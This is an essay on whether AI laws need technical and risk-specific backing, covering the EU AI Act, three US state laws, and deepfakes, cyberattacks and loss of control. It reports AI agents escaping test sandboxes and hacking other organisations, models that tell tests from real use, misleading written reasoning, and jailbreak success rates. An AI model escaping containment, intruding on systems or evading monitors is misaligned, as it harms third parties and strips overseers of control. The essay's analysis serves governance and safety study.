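# Do AI laws need technical and risk-specific measures to back them up? Deepfakes, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control

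## What AI laws require and what could be added to them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place general duties on the companies that build or use it, such as assessing a system's risks, publishing a safety plan or telling people they are dealing with a machine. The European Union adopted the broadest of them, the AI Act, in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws for the most powerful systems. People who agree that the risks are serious disagree about whether such general laws are enough. Some want technical tools that make the duties workable, or separate rules for particular harms. Others would rather strengthen society's defences or slow AI development.

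One duty in the AI Act shows where the disagreement comes from. Article 50 requires a company that offers a generative AI system to make its output detectable as artificial, by means that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Somebody still has to build the detector. For pictures, engineers might design a watermark, a hidden pattern in AI output that a detector with the right key can find, and then get the detector to the newsrooms and platforms that need it. Or the company might attach provenance metadata, signed information in the file that records its origin and later edits. Conventus Law points out that the duty also falls on companies that only built a product around somebody else's model. Such a company may be unable to make good marking tools itself. If good tools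 do not exist, the duty requires less, because it extends only as far as is "technically feasible".

### The basic terms

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The model behind a chatbot may also write software, summarise contracts and answer a shop's customer emails. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term in much the same way. The AI Act adds the notion of *systemic risk* for the most capable of these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale.

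A *governance framework*, such as the AI Act, is a set of general legal duties on those who build or use AI, together with the codes that spell out those duties and the regulators who enforce them. A *technical measure* is a tool or engineering practice that prevents, detects or limits harm, or that lets someone check whether a company is following a rule. Examples include watermarks, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do) and software that monitors a model in use.

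A *risk-specific rule* is a legal duty or ban for one kind of harm. A statute that sets up a governance framework can also contain risk-specific rules. The AI Act is a general law, for example, but EU lawmakers have added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. *Societal resilience* is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI that already exists. Examples include a bank's practice of calling customers back before acting on a voice message and a hospital's ability to restore its records from a backup after an attack.

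In practice, legal requirements and technical measures overlap. The EU's code for the most capable models already commits companies to run evaluations, but how good those evaluations are is still an open question.

### The European Union

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth applies from December 2026 and covers nudification apps and other systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs.

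Those categories depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Act gives the makers of such models separate duties. All of them must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These are mostly documentation duties. If a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, its maker must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

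"Mitigate" leaves a great deal open. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, whose Safety and Security chapter describes one way for a company to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, hosts an unofficial copy. A company that signs must always examine four risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out:

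- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about;
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

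The company must also look for further risks. The chapter's examples of such risks include sexual images made without consent.

For each risk, the company then gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen and estimates how likely and severe it would be. It compares this estimate with the criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. Before release, the company sends a report on this process to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

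This comes closer to a duty to prevent harm than anything in the American laws, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them, and the chapter expects methods that are at least "state of the art" in many cases, so a company cannot pick whatever test its model passes. Still, a regulator who wants to challenge the criteria needs some independent way to measure the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* also notes that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. By contrast, the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard.

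Much therefore depends on the AI Office. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Office can interview company staff during investigations, and the Commission can fine a company or cut off its access to the EU market. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted a much larger staff, with 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 across the whole team that implements the Act, for rules they expected to bind only about 5 to 15 companies.

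### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share a template and many of the same sentences. They cover "frontier" models, which are trained with the largest amounts of computing power, and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together the laws are in effect a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

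California acted first, with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill that the legislature had passed but Newsom vetoed. SB 53 follows the advice of an expert group he convened, and the California State Assembly's analysis calls it "very light-touch", with transparency as its means of achieving safety.

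The core of SB 53, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is a duty to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". (The word means something narrower here than in "governance framework": it is one company's safety plan.) The plan has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including:

- the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of contributing to a catastrophe;
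- the safeguards it applies at those thresholds;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of its unreleased models;
- the risks of using its own models internally, such as a model that gets around the company's oversight.

With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

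Nearly all of these requirements are about documenting and reporting. The preventive one is that developers must follow their own plans. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own plan. The safeguards a developer is legally bound to are therefore only as strong as the ones it promises. None of the three states sets a level of risk above which a developer has to hold a model back.

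The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps this design but makes it somewhat stricter. The plan must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file with the office to operate a frontier model in New York. The publishing duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026).

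Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect in two steps. On 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement, and protections for employees who report dangers take effect. The safety plan becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2028, as does a yearly independent audit, the law's one real novelty. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, has access to unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the statute. The developer then publishes a redacted copy. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but it offers less protection against a weak plan, because the auditor mainly judges compliance with the law, and the law lets the developer set the thresholds.

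As of December 2026, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect within weeks, and Illinois's plan and audit requirements follow a year later. China's regulators have instead mostly issued binding rules for particular services, such as public chatbots and AI-made media. Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) describes the EU, American and Chinese approaches as sharply different.

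### Three risks that test the laws

Three risks make good tests because they put different demands on a law.

*Deepfakes* are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people or events. The AI Act's definition also covers objects and places. Whether something counts depends partly on what the audience expects, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives film special effects as an example that would probably not count. Deepfakes are common, and the typical victim is one person, who may face a scam, blackmail or a fake sexual image. Bengio and colleagues regard such harms as well documented but find little systematic data on how widespread or severe they are. The person responsible is often an ordinary user, which is a difficulty for a law that addresses companies. In the European Commission's reading, the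 AI Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media. The Act can still apply to the company that supplied the tool.

*Autonomous cyberattacks* are attacks in which an AI system does much of the work itself, from finding a flaw in software to breaking in through it. Attackers and defenders can use the same models. A model's skill at finding flaws helps software owners repair them as much as it helps intruders exploit them, so restricting the model may also hinder defenders. The harm can reach far beyond one victim because many organisations run the same software.

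*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended, in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. No outside wrongdoer is necessary, because the system itself is the source of the harm. Punishment and deterrence, on which the law leans in the other two cases, can then work only on the developer, who may have meant no harm and may not know that anything is wrong. Testing is also harder. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. (The same review classes deepfakes and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.)

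A single event can fall into more than one category. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed a similar intrusion, as ABC News reported. Both intrusions were cyberattacks as well as failures of control, and no criminal directed them.

The laws do not cover the three risks equally. The EU's safety chapter lists cyber offence and loss of control among its four compulsory risks, but mentions sexual deepfakes only as examples for the wider search for risks. The American definitions are much narrower. In New York and Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" means a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fake nude of one schoolgirl falls far below that threshold. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with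 "no meaningful human oversight", which appears to exclude an attack in which a criminal gang directs an AI system step by step, however large the damage. A model's evasion of its developer's control also counts, but only at the same scale of harm.

### Five answers

People have drawn different conclusions from gaps like these, but the conclusions are compatible in principle and few people hold just one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the start of enforcement "an important step towards AI that people and businesses can understand and trust", which supports using the law without ruling out other measures. People disagree mostly about which measures should come first and which are worth their cost.

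| Answer | What it would mean | Who holds it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law | Use the powers in laws already passed before writing new ones | Henna Virkkunen |
| Add techniques | Build better tests, marks and monitoring, and hire regulators who understand them | The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter, who asked for more technical staff at the AI Office |
| Add specific rules | Ban or regulate one harm at a time | The EU lawmakers who added the nudification ban to the AI Act |
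| Strengthen society | Prepare people and institutions to withstand AI that is already in use | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton |
| Slow development | Delay or forbid the training of stronger models | The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause |

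## The case that existing law is enough

Two groups argue that governments already have the law they need, but they mean different laws. The European Commission points to the AI Act and the duties it places on developers. The other group, which is mostly American, points to much older law on fraud, computer crime, privacy and liability, and tends to regard statutes like the AI Act as a mistake.

### The European Commission's argument

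Henna Virkkunen, giving the Commission's view in an interview on 9 October, said "we in Europe are well equipped" on the safety of very capable models (quoted in The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs or using websites) had repeatedly broken out of tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a blunter statement from September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for a slowdown in AI development. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

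EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act two years before these incidents, so it is fair to ask whether it suits them. Part of the Commission's answer is that a provider's duties continue after a model's release. It told Soares that a provider must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.)

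More importantly, the Act makes the provider look for the risks. If a new model can break into a kind of industrial control system that no earlier model could, the provider has to find that ability, judge how dangerous it is and reduce the danger, even if no legislator has heard of it. A law that listed the dangerous abilities of 2024's models would not cover it. Virkkunen used this argument against technology companies that call the rules outdated. She said in a Reuters interview that appears in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring.

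A general duty is only useful if somebody can enforce it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other information.
2. Under Article 92, if the information is insufficient or the Act's scientific advisers raise an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to give access, which can include source code.
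3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Behind these stands a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. (Some news reports give a ceiling of 7%, but that one applies to the Act's prohibited practices, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) explains.)

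Another provision greatly strengthens the Commission's case. It lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue with a provider before requiring measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. In effect, the Commission can turn a vague duty into a precise rule for one company without going back to parliament. For example, a developer might commit to testing its models' hacking skills only on machines with no internet connection.

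Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and a lead negotiator on the AI Act, holds a more cautious version of this view. He agrees that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run evaluations, require mitigation and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. But he told Soares that the Commission must give the Office "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" so that it can act immediately. Benifei's version is easier to defend than the spokesperson's because it recognizes that the Office may lack the means to use its legal powers.

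"Everything in place" overstates even what is on the statute book. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also added the ban on nudification apps, which suggests that lawmakers did not trust the general duties to deal with sexual deepfakes. The Commission has also drawn up an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that advanced AI can produce working attacks on software flaws in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. In the same month as the spokesperson's remark, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring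 the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

None of this contradicts Virkkunen, who was talking about the law on developers of very capable models, but it narrows the claim. The Commission thinks the AI Act is sufficient as a law on those developers, and it is adding other measures alongside it.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. It sent more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request was less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. Constantin (2026) reports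 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission later also asked about transparency and copyright.

In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged those documents insufficient. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and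 was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

After four months, the Office has shown that it can ask questions quickly and won't accept whatever a company sends, but not yet that it can make a developer of advanced models do something it doesn't want to do.

That is not slow by the Commission's own standards. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after the proceedings began. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality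 took it more seriously once the Commission started asking questions. Draft procedural rules for the AI Office also allow for long cases. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

This patience is reasonable, because a fined company will go to court, and losing there would weaken every later threat. But a developer may release several generations of models in the time that the X case took. A fine in 2028 for an escape in 2026 could still deter, but it would come too late for the models released in 2027. The powers to evaluate models and require mitigation are quicker and so better suited to the pace of AI, but they also need the most technical staff.

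The Commission has few staff to enforce the AI Act. The unit that deals with the most advanced models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Politis reported that this unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts for the two units during 2027. That would bring the total to about 110, while Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

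Staff numbers are a crude measure of the Office's capacity, because it has other sources of help. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, which can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, which may be more useful than another dozen officials. Still, few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and Christoph considers that shortage a separate limit on enforcement.

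The shortage matters most when a company does not volunteer information. In May 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers. According to Soares, the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the incident, although the AI Act required it to. The Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, three organisations, including Pour Demain, therefore ask for the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also ask the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

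Some critics are harsher. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, has written that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. These complaints are more about the Commission than about the law, and Benifei could agree with nearly all of them. They would count more against the law if the Office had failed despite having a large staff and clear political support.

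### A duty to mitigate needs a mitigation that works

The AI Act can oblige a company to reduce a risk that nobody foresaw, but it cannot supply the method, and better funding for the AI Office would not change that. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the recent incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". If Hobbs is right, a company can follow the best available practice, satisfy its regulator and still lose control of a model. The duty to label deepfakes has the same weakness. The Commission seems aware of the problem, since it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

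Defenders of the Act reasonably reply that a crude mitigation nearly always exists. A company can keep an agent off the internet if nobody knows how to make it safe there, and can limit who uses a model, or not release it, if nobody can stop it from helping attackers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks regulators should spell out which mitigations they could require, including cutting internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Article 93 allows the AI Office to require such mitigations for models on the market, although lawyers disagree about whether it covers models still in testing.

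The reply works only if the Office is willing to impose costly measures and those measures are effective. Pandit points out that a provider can say it has dealt with the problem, or shut down one model and carry on with another. Recall is also a weaker remedy for AI than for cars. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, no EU order will bring back the copies. The company then has to mitigate the risk before release, and the regulator has to know beforehand that mitigation is needed, which again depends on good tests.

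### The argument for regulating conduct

The second group would not give a regulator these powers, because its members think the law should punish harmful acts rather than regulate the technology. A pensioner tricked by a cloned voice into sending money is a victim of fraud, which is illegal with or without AI. Breaking into a hospital's computers is also a crime, whatever software is used.

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge and legal scholar, made a similar argument about the internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). He argued that it needed no special body of law, just as horses don't. Courts decide cases about horse sales and horse kicks under the general rules on contracts and injuries, and in his view a separate "law of the horse" would only obscure those rules.

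American officials have taken up parts of this argument. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was warning companies, though, not arguing against new legislation. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, went further in 2024. The agency had brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, because customers could use it to mass-produce fake product reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that the agency should not treat a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside its order against the company.

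Investors make the same case more broadly. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI companies and fought California's SB 1047, wants governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. The firm stands to gain from that, but the argument has force because a rule on a general-purpose model affects everyone who uses it, and most of them do nothing wrong. Limits on a model's hacking skills also hamper defenders, whereas a law against breaking into computer systems burdens only intruders. Courts also have an easier task than regulators in one respect, because they judge harm that has already happened, while regulators have to forecast it.

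US regulators have already used older law to punish a deepfake caller. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call, arranged by the political consultant Steve Kramer, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. That September, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million. It did not need a deepfake statute because he had disguised the number the calls came from, and rules against deceptive caller ID had existed for more than a decade. The agency also decided that a 1991 law on calls with an "artificial" voice covers AI clones.

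The outcome was fast and fairly severe, but it depended on luck, because older law covers a new harm only when it happens to resemble an old one. Kramer was fined for the false phone number, not the false voice, so the fine would not have applied if he had posted the same recording on social media. State prosecutors also charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

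### Late punishment, missing culprits and missing intent

Supporters of regulating conduct argue that the prospect of punishment deters harm, in reply to the usual objection that punishment comes after the harm. A company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to prevent it, and it probably knows better than any official how to do so.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the threat of lawsuits works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does. It also saves the cost of supervising the many who never cause harm. It works badly when those responsible could not pay for all the damage or would probably never be sued. Shavell concluded that many activities need both liability and safety rules.

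Advanced AI meets the first condition, since developers know far more about their models than officials do. It does much less well on the other two. Few victims of a fake nude will learn who made it, and if they do, the culprit may be a classmate with no money. A ransomware gang (criminals who lock up an organisation's files and demand payment) may work from a country that does not extradite. A large AI developer is easy to find and has money, but an attack that shut down hospitals in several countries could cause more damage than the company could pay for. Once damages exceed everything the company owns, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra, so liability gives it no further incentive to prevent one.

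Defenders of existing law can rightly reply that foreign hackers escaped justice long before AI, and that a new statute on AI models would not bring them to court either. But AI seems to make the problem of unreachable culprits larger. A briefing by Martina Prpic of the European Parliament's research service, summarised by Uuk, finds that AI has lowered the barriers to some crimes. It has also let some offenders keep their distance from what they do, which makes it harder to link them to the crime and prosecute them. The obvious remedy is to pursue people within reach, such as the company that sells the nudification app. But that punishes the maker of a tool for what its users do, which Ferguson objected to in the Rytr case, and it comes close to regulating the technology itself.

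Loss of control raises a different problem, because there may be no culprit. The main American statute on computer crime punishes people who *intentionally* get into a computer without permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted them to. Criminal law fits such a case poorly, which leaves a civil claim for negligence. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. To decide what counts as careful containment of an AI agent, courts would probably look to technical standards and industry practice, so even a law about conduct would need some agreed measure of safe engineering.

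European liability law has gaps here too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, notes that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and that it is unclear whether an AI developer could escape liability by saying it never wanted the model to get out. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Several members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, now want new liability rules, Uuk said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Someone who believes in regulating conduct could welcome such rules, since they would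 make developers pay for harm without telling them how to build a model, but they would still be new law.

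## The case for technical measures that make rules work

Regulators enforcing the AI Act and courts deciding whether a developer was careless both need a reliable way to tell how dangerous an AI system is, but often nobody has one. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that the problem is general, because lawmakers write rules that depend on tools engineers have not yet built. They use the term *technical AI governance* for technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, and they list 101 open research questions in the field.

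### What technical work can do for a rule

Reuel and colleagues describe three uses for technical work. It can *identify* where society needs a rule. For example, researchers who follow progress in AI video can warn lawmakers that convincing deepfakes are coming. It can also *inform* a choice between rules. Legislators may need technical details they don't know to decide whether developers should register their models or only disclose facts about them. It can also *enhance* a rule by making it enforceable. Outside auditors can often only send a model questions and read the answers, so better ways of testing under those conditions would let more auditors check whether a company complies.

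The paper sorts the open problems by six *capacities*, which are things that people need to be able to do in order to govern AI. Each capacity can concern the data that goes into a model, the computing hardware, the model itself or its use in the world. In each case there is a legal duty that depends on a tool which was missing or inadequate when the paper appeared. (The Illinois and California laws are newer than the paper but need the same tools.)

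| Capacity | A legal duty that depends on it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment: finding out what a system can do and what effects it has | The AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk | A way to know whether tests have found most of a model's dangerous abilities |
| Access: letting outsiders examine a system | Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 | A way to open a model to close study without exposing it to theft |
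| Verification: checking a specific claim | US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips | A way to tell where a chip is after export |
| Security: keeping intruders and thieves out | The AI Act requires protection of models with systemic risk against theft | Proven defences against insiders as well as outside hackers |
| Operationalization: turning a broad aim into a precise requirement | The AI Act presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training computation | A better indicator of danger than computation |
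| Ecosystem monitoring: following how AI develops and what harm it does | California requires reports of critical safety incidents | Agreement on the technical details that make a report useful |

A legal duty to evaluate AI models can be much weaker when reliable tests don't exist. Testers mostly give a model tasks and watch what it does. If it breaks into a practice network, they know it can, but if it fails, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or they asked in the wrong way, since a small change of wording can alter the result. Such tests therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Testers also can't try every possible input. Reuel and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could receive about 10<sup>94</sup> different inputs of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> particles.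 They warn that a law requiring companies to pass unreliable tests before release may create a false sense of security.

Better tools would also ease conflicts between duties. Auditors who see only a model's answers can reach misleading conclusions, and they learn more if they can study its internal workings. But giving more people that access creates more ways to steal the model. One possible solution is a secure computing system that lets auditors test the model without seeing its unencrypted weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers have built early versions of such systems, but auditors have little experience using them.

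In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) surveyed legislation in the EU, the United States and China and found similar problems in all three. China, for instance, requires companies to mark AI-made media, but people can remove or fake many of the marks. They argue that, besides better tools, governments need people who can classify systems by risk and carry out audits, and courts need advisers who can explain technical evidence. On this view, the AI Office's shortages of staff and of good tests are parts of one problem, because a regulator without engineers can neither build the tests nor tell whether a company has used them properly.

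### Safeguards in training, in use and after release

A duty to reduce a risk also depends on techniques that make an AI system itself safer, which Reuel and colleagues mostly leave out. Bengio and colleagues sort these techniques by the stage at which people apply them. For example, people could apply them to an image generator that someone could use to make fake nudes.

During training, the developer can remove pictures of naked people from the data so that the model learns less about how to produce them. Bengio and colleagues rate data filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, especially those that depend on a broad field of knowledge. It is less effective against narrow behaviours, and filtering datasets of this size is expensive and prone to error. The developer can also train the model to refuse. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and training steers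 it towards the ones they like. This generally works well, but it can also produce a model that flatters its users. To make refusals harder to get round, developers attack their own models and train them to resist each attack. Nearly all developers do this with their most advanced models, but it protects mainly against the kinds of attack they have thought of, and other people keep finding new ones.

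Once people are using the model, the company can filter their requests and check each picture before it reaches them. Bengio and colleagues consider filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although the filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. The company can also close the accounts of people who keep asking for fake nudes.

AI agents need other controls at this stage:

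- Software can read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. This often exposes a bad plan, but the written reasoning can be misleading, particularly if developers have trained the model to make it look harmless.
- A person can approve each important action. That helps where there is time for it, but people tend to trust automated systems too much.
- A sandbox, a closed environment that cuts the agent off from the outside world, limits the damage it can do. It also stops the agent from doing any job that requires the internet, and it has to hold, which the test environment that OpenAI's models left in May 2026 did not.

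Watermarks and provenance metadata can help platforms and researchers trace a picture after it has spread. Other techniques help them work out which model somebody has copied or modified. None of these measures stops anyone from making the picture, and Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove or forge the marks. The main value of tracing is to show who is using AI for what, which a regulator needs to know anyway.

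In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on how often specially written inputs get round a model's safeguards. Skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, which would mean a success rate of about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The rate had been falling, and the figures cover only models released up to the middle of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Still, they suggest that safeguards which stop most casual misuse can fail against a patient attacker.

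### Why several weak safeguards can be strong

Since each safeguard has gaps, Bengio and colleagues recommend using several in sequence, an approach known as defence in depth. They compare it with combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections, though none stops every one.

The arithmetic is encouraging at first. Suppose a company uses three safeguards and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, 1,000 attempts shrink to 100 after the first safeguard, 10 after the second and 1 after the third:

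0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three safeguards share. Those 50 attempts get past all three, while hardly any of the other 950 do. About 5% of attempts then succeed, roughly fifty times as many as before.

Testing the three safeguards separately would not reveal the difference, because each could miss 10% of attempts in both cases. A company could truthfully report that each safeguard works 90% of the time, and the regulator would still not know whether one attempt in 1,000 gets through or one in 20. Someone has to attack the whole system at once to find out.

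AI models are quite likely to share weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models developed separately can have the same vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. If a company uses one language model to check the output of another, the same trick may work on both. Different kinds of safeguards are less likely to fail together. For example, a limit on what an agent can reach on a network still applies when the agent fails to detect that a request is harmful.

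Attackers can also get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and an attacker automates 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Layers that only block attempts are therefore weaker than they look, unless someone also notices the failed attempts and cuts the attacker off.

A company can layer safeguards only while it controls the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without the filters and monitoring, leaving only the safeguards trained into the model. Bengio and colleagues found that a little further training can undo some of those too. Removing harmful material from the training data seems to give more lasting protection.

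### Checking on rivals through their chips

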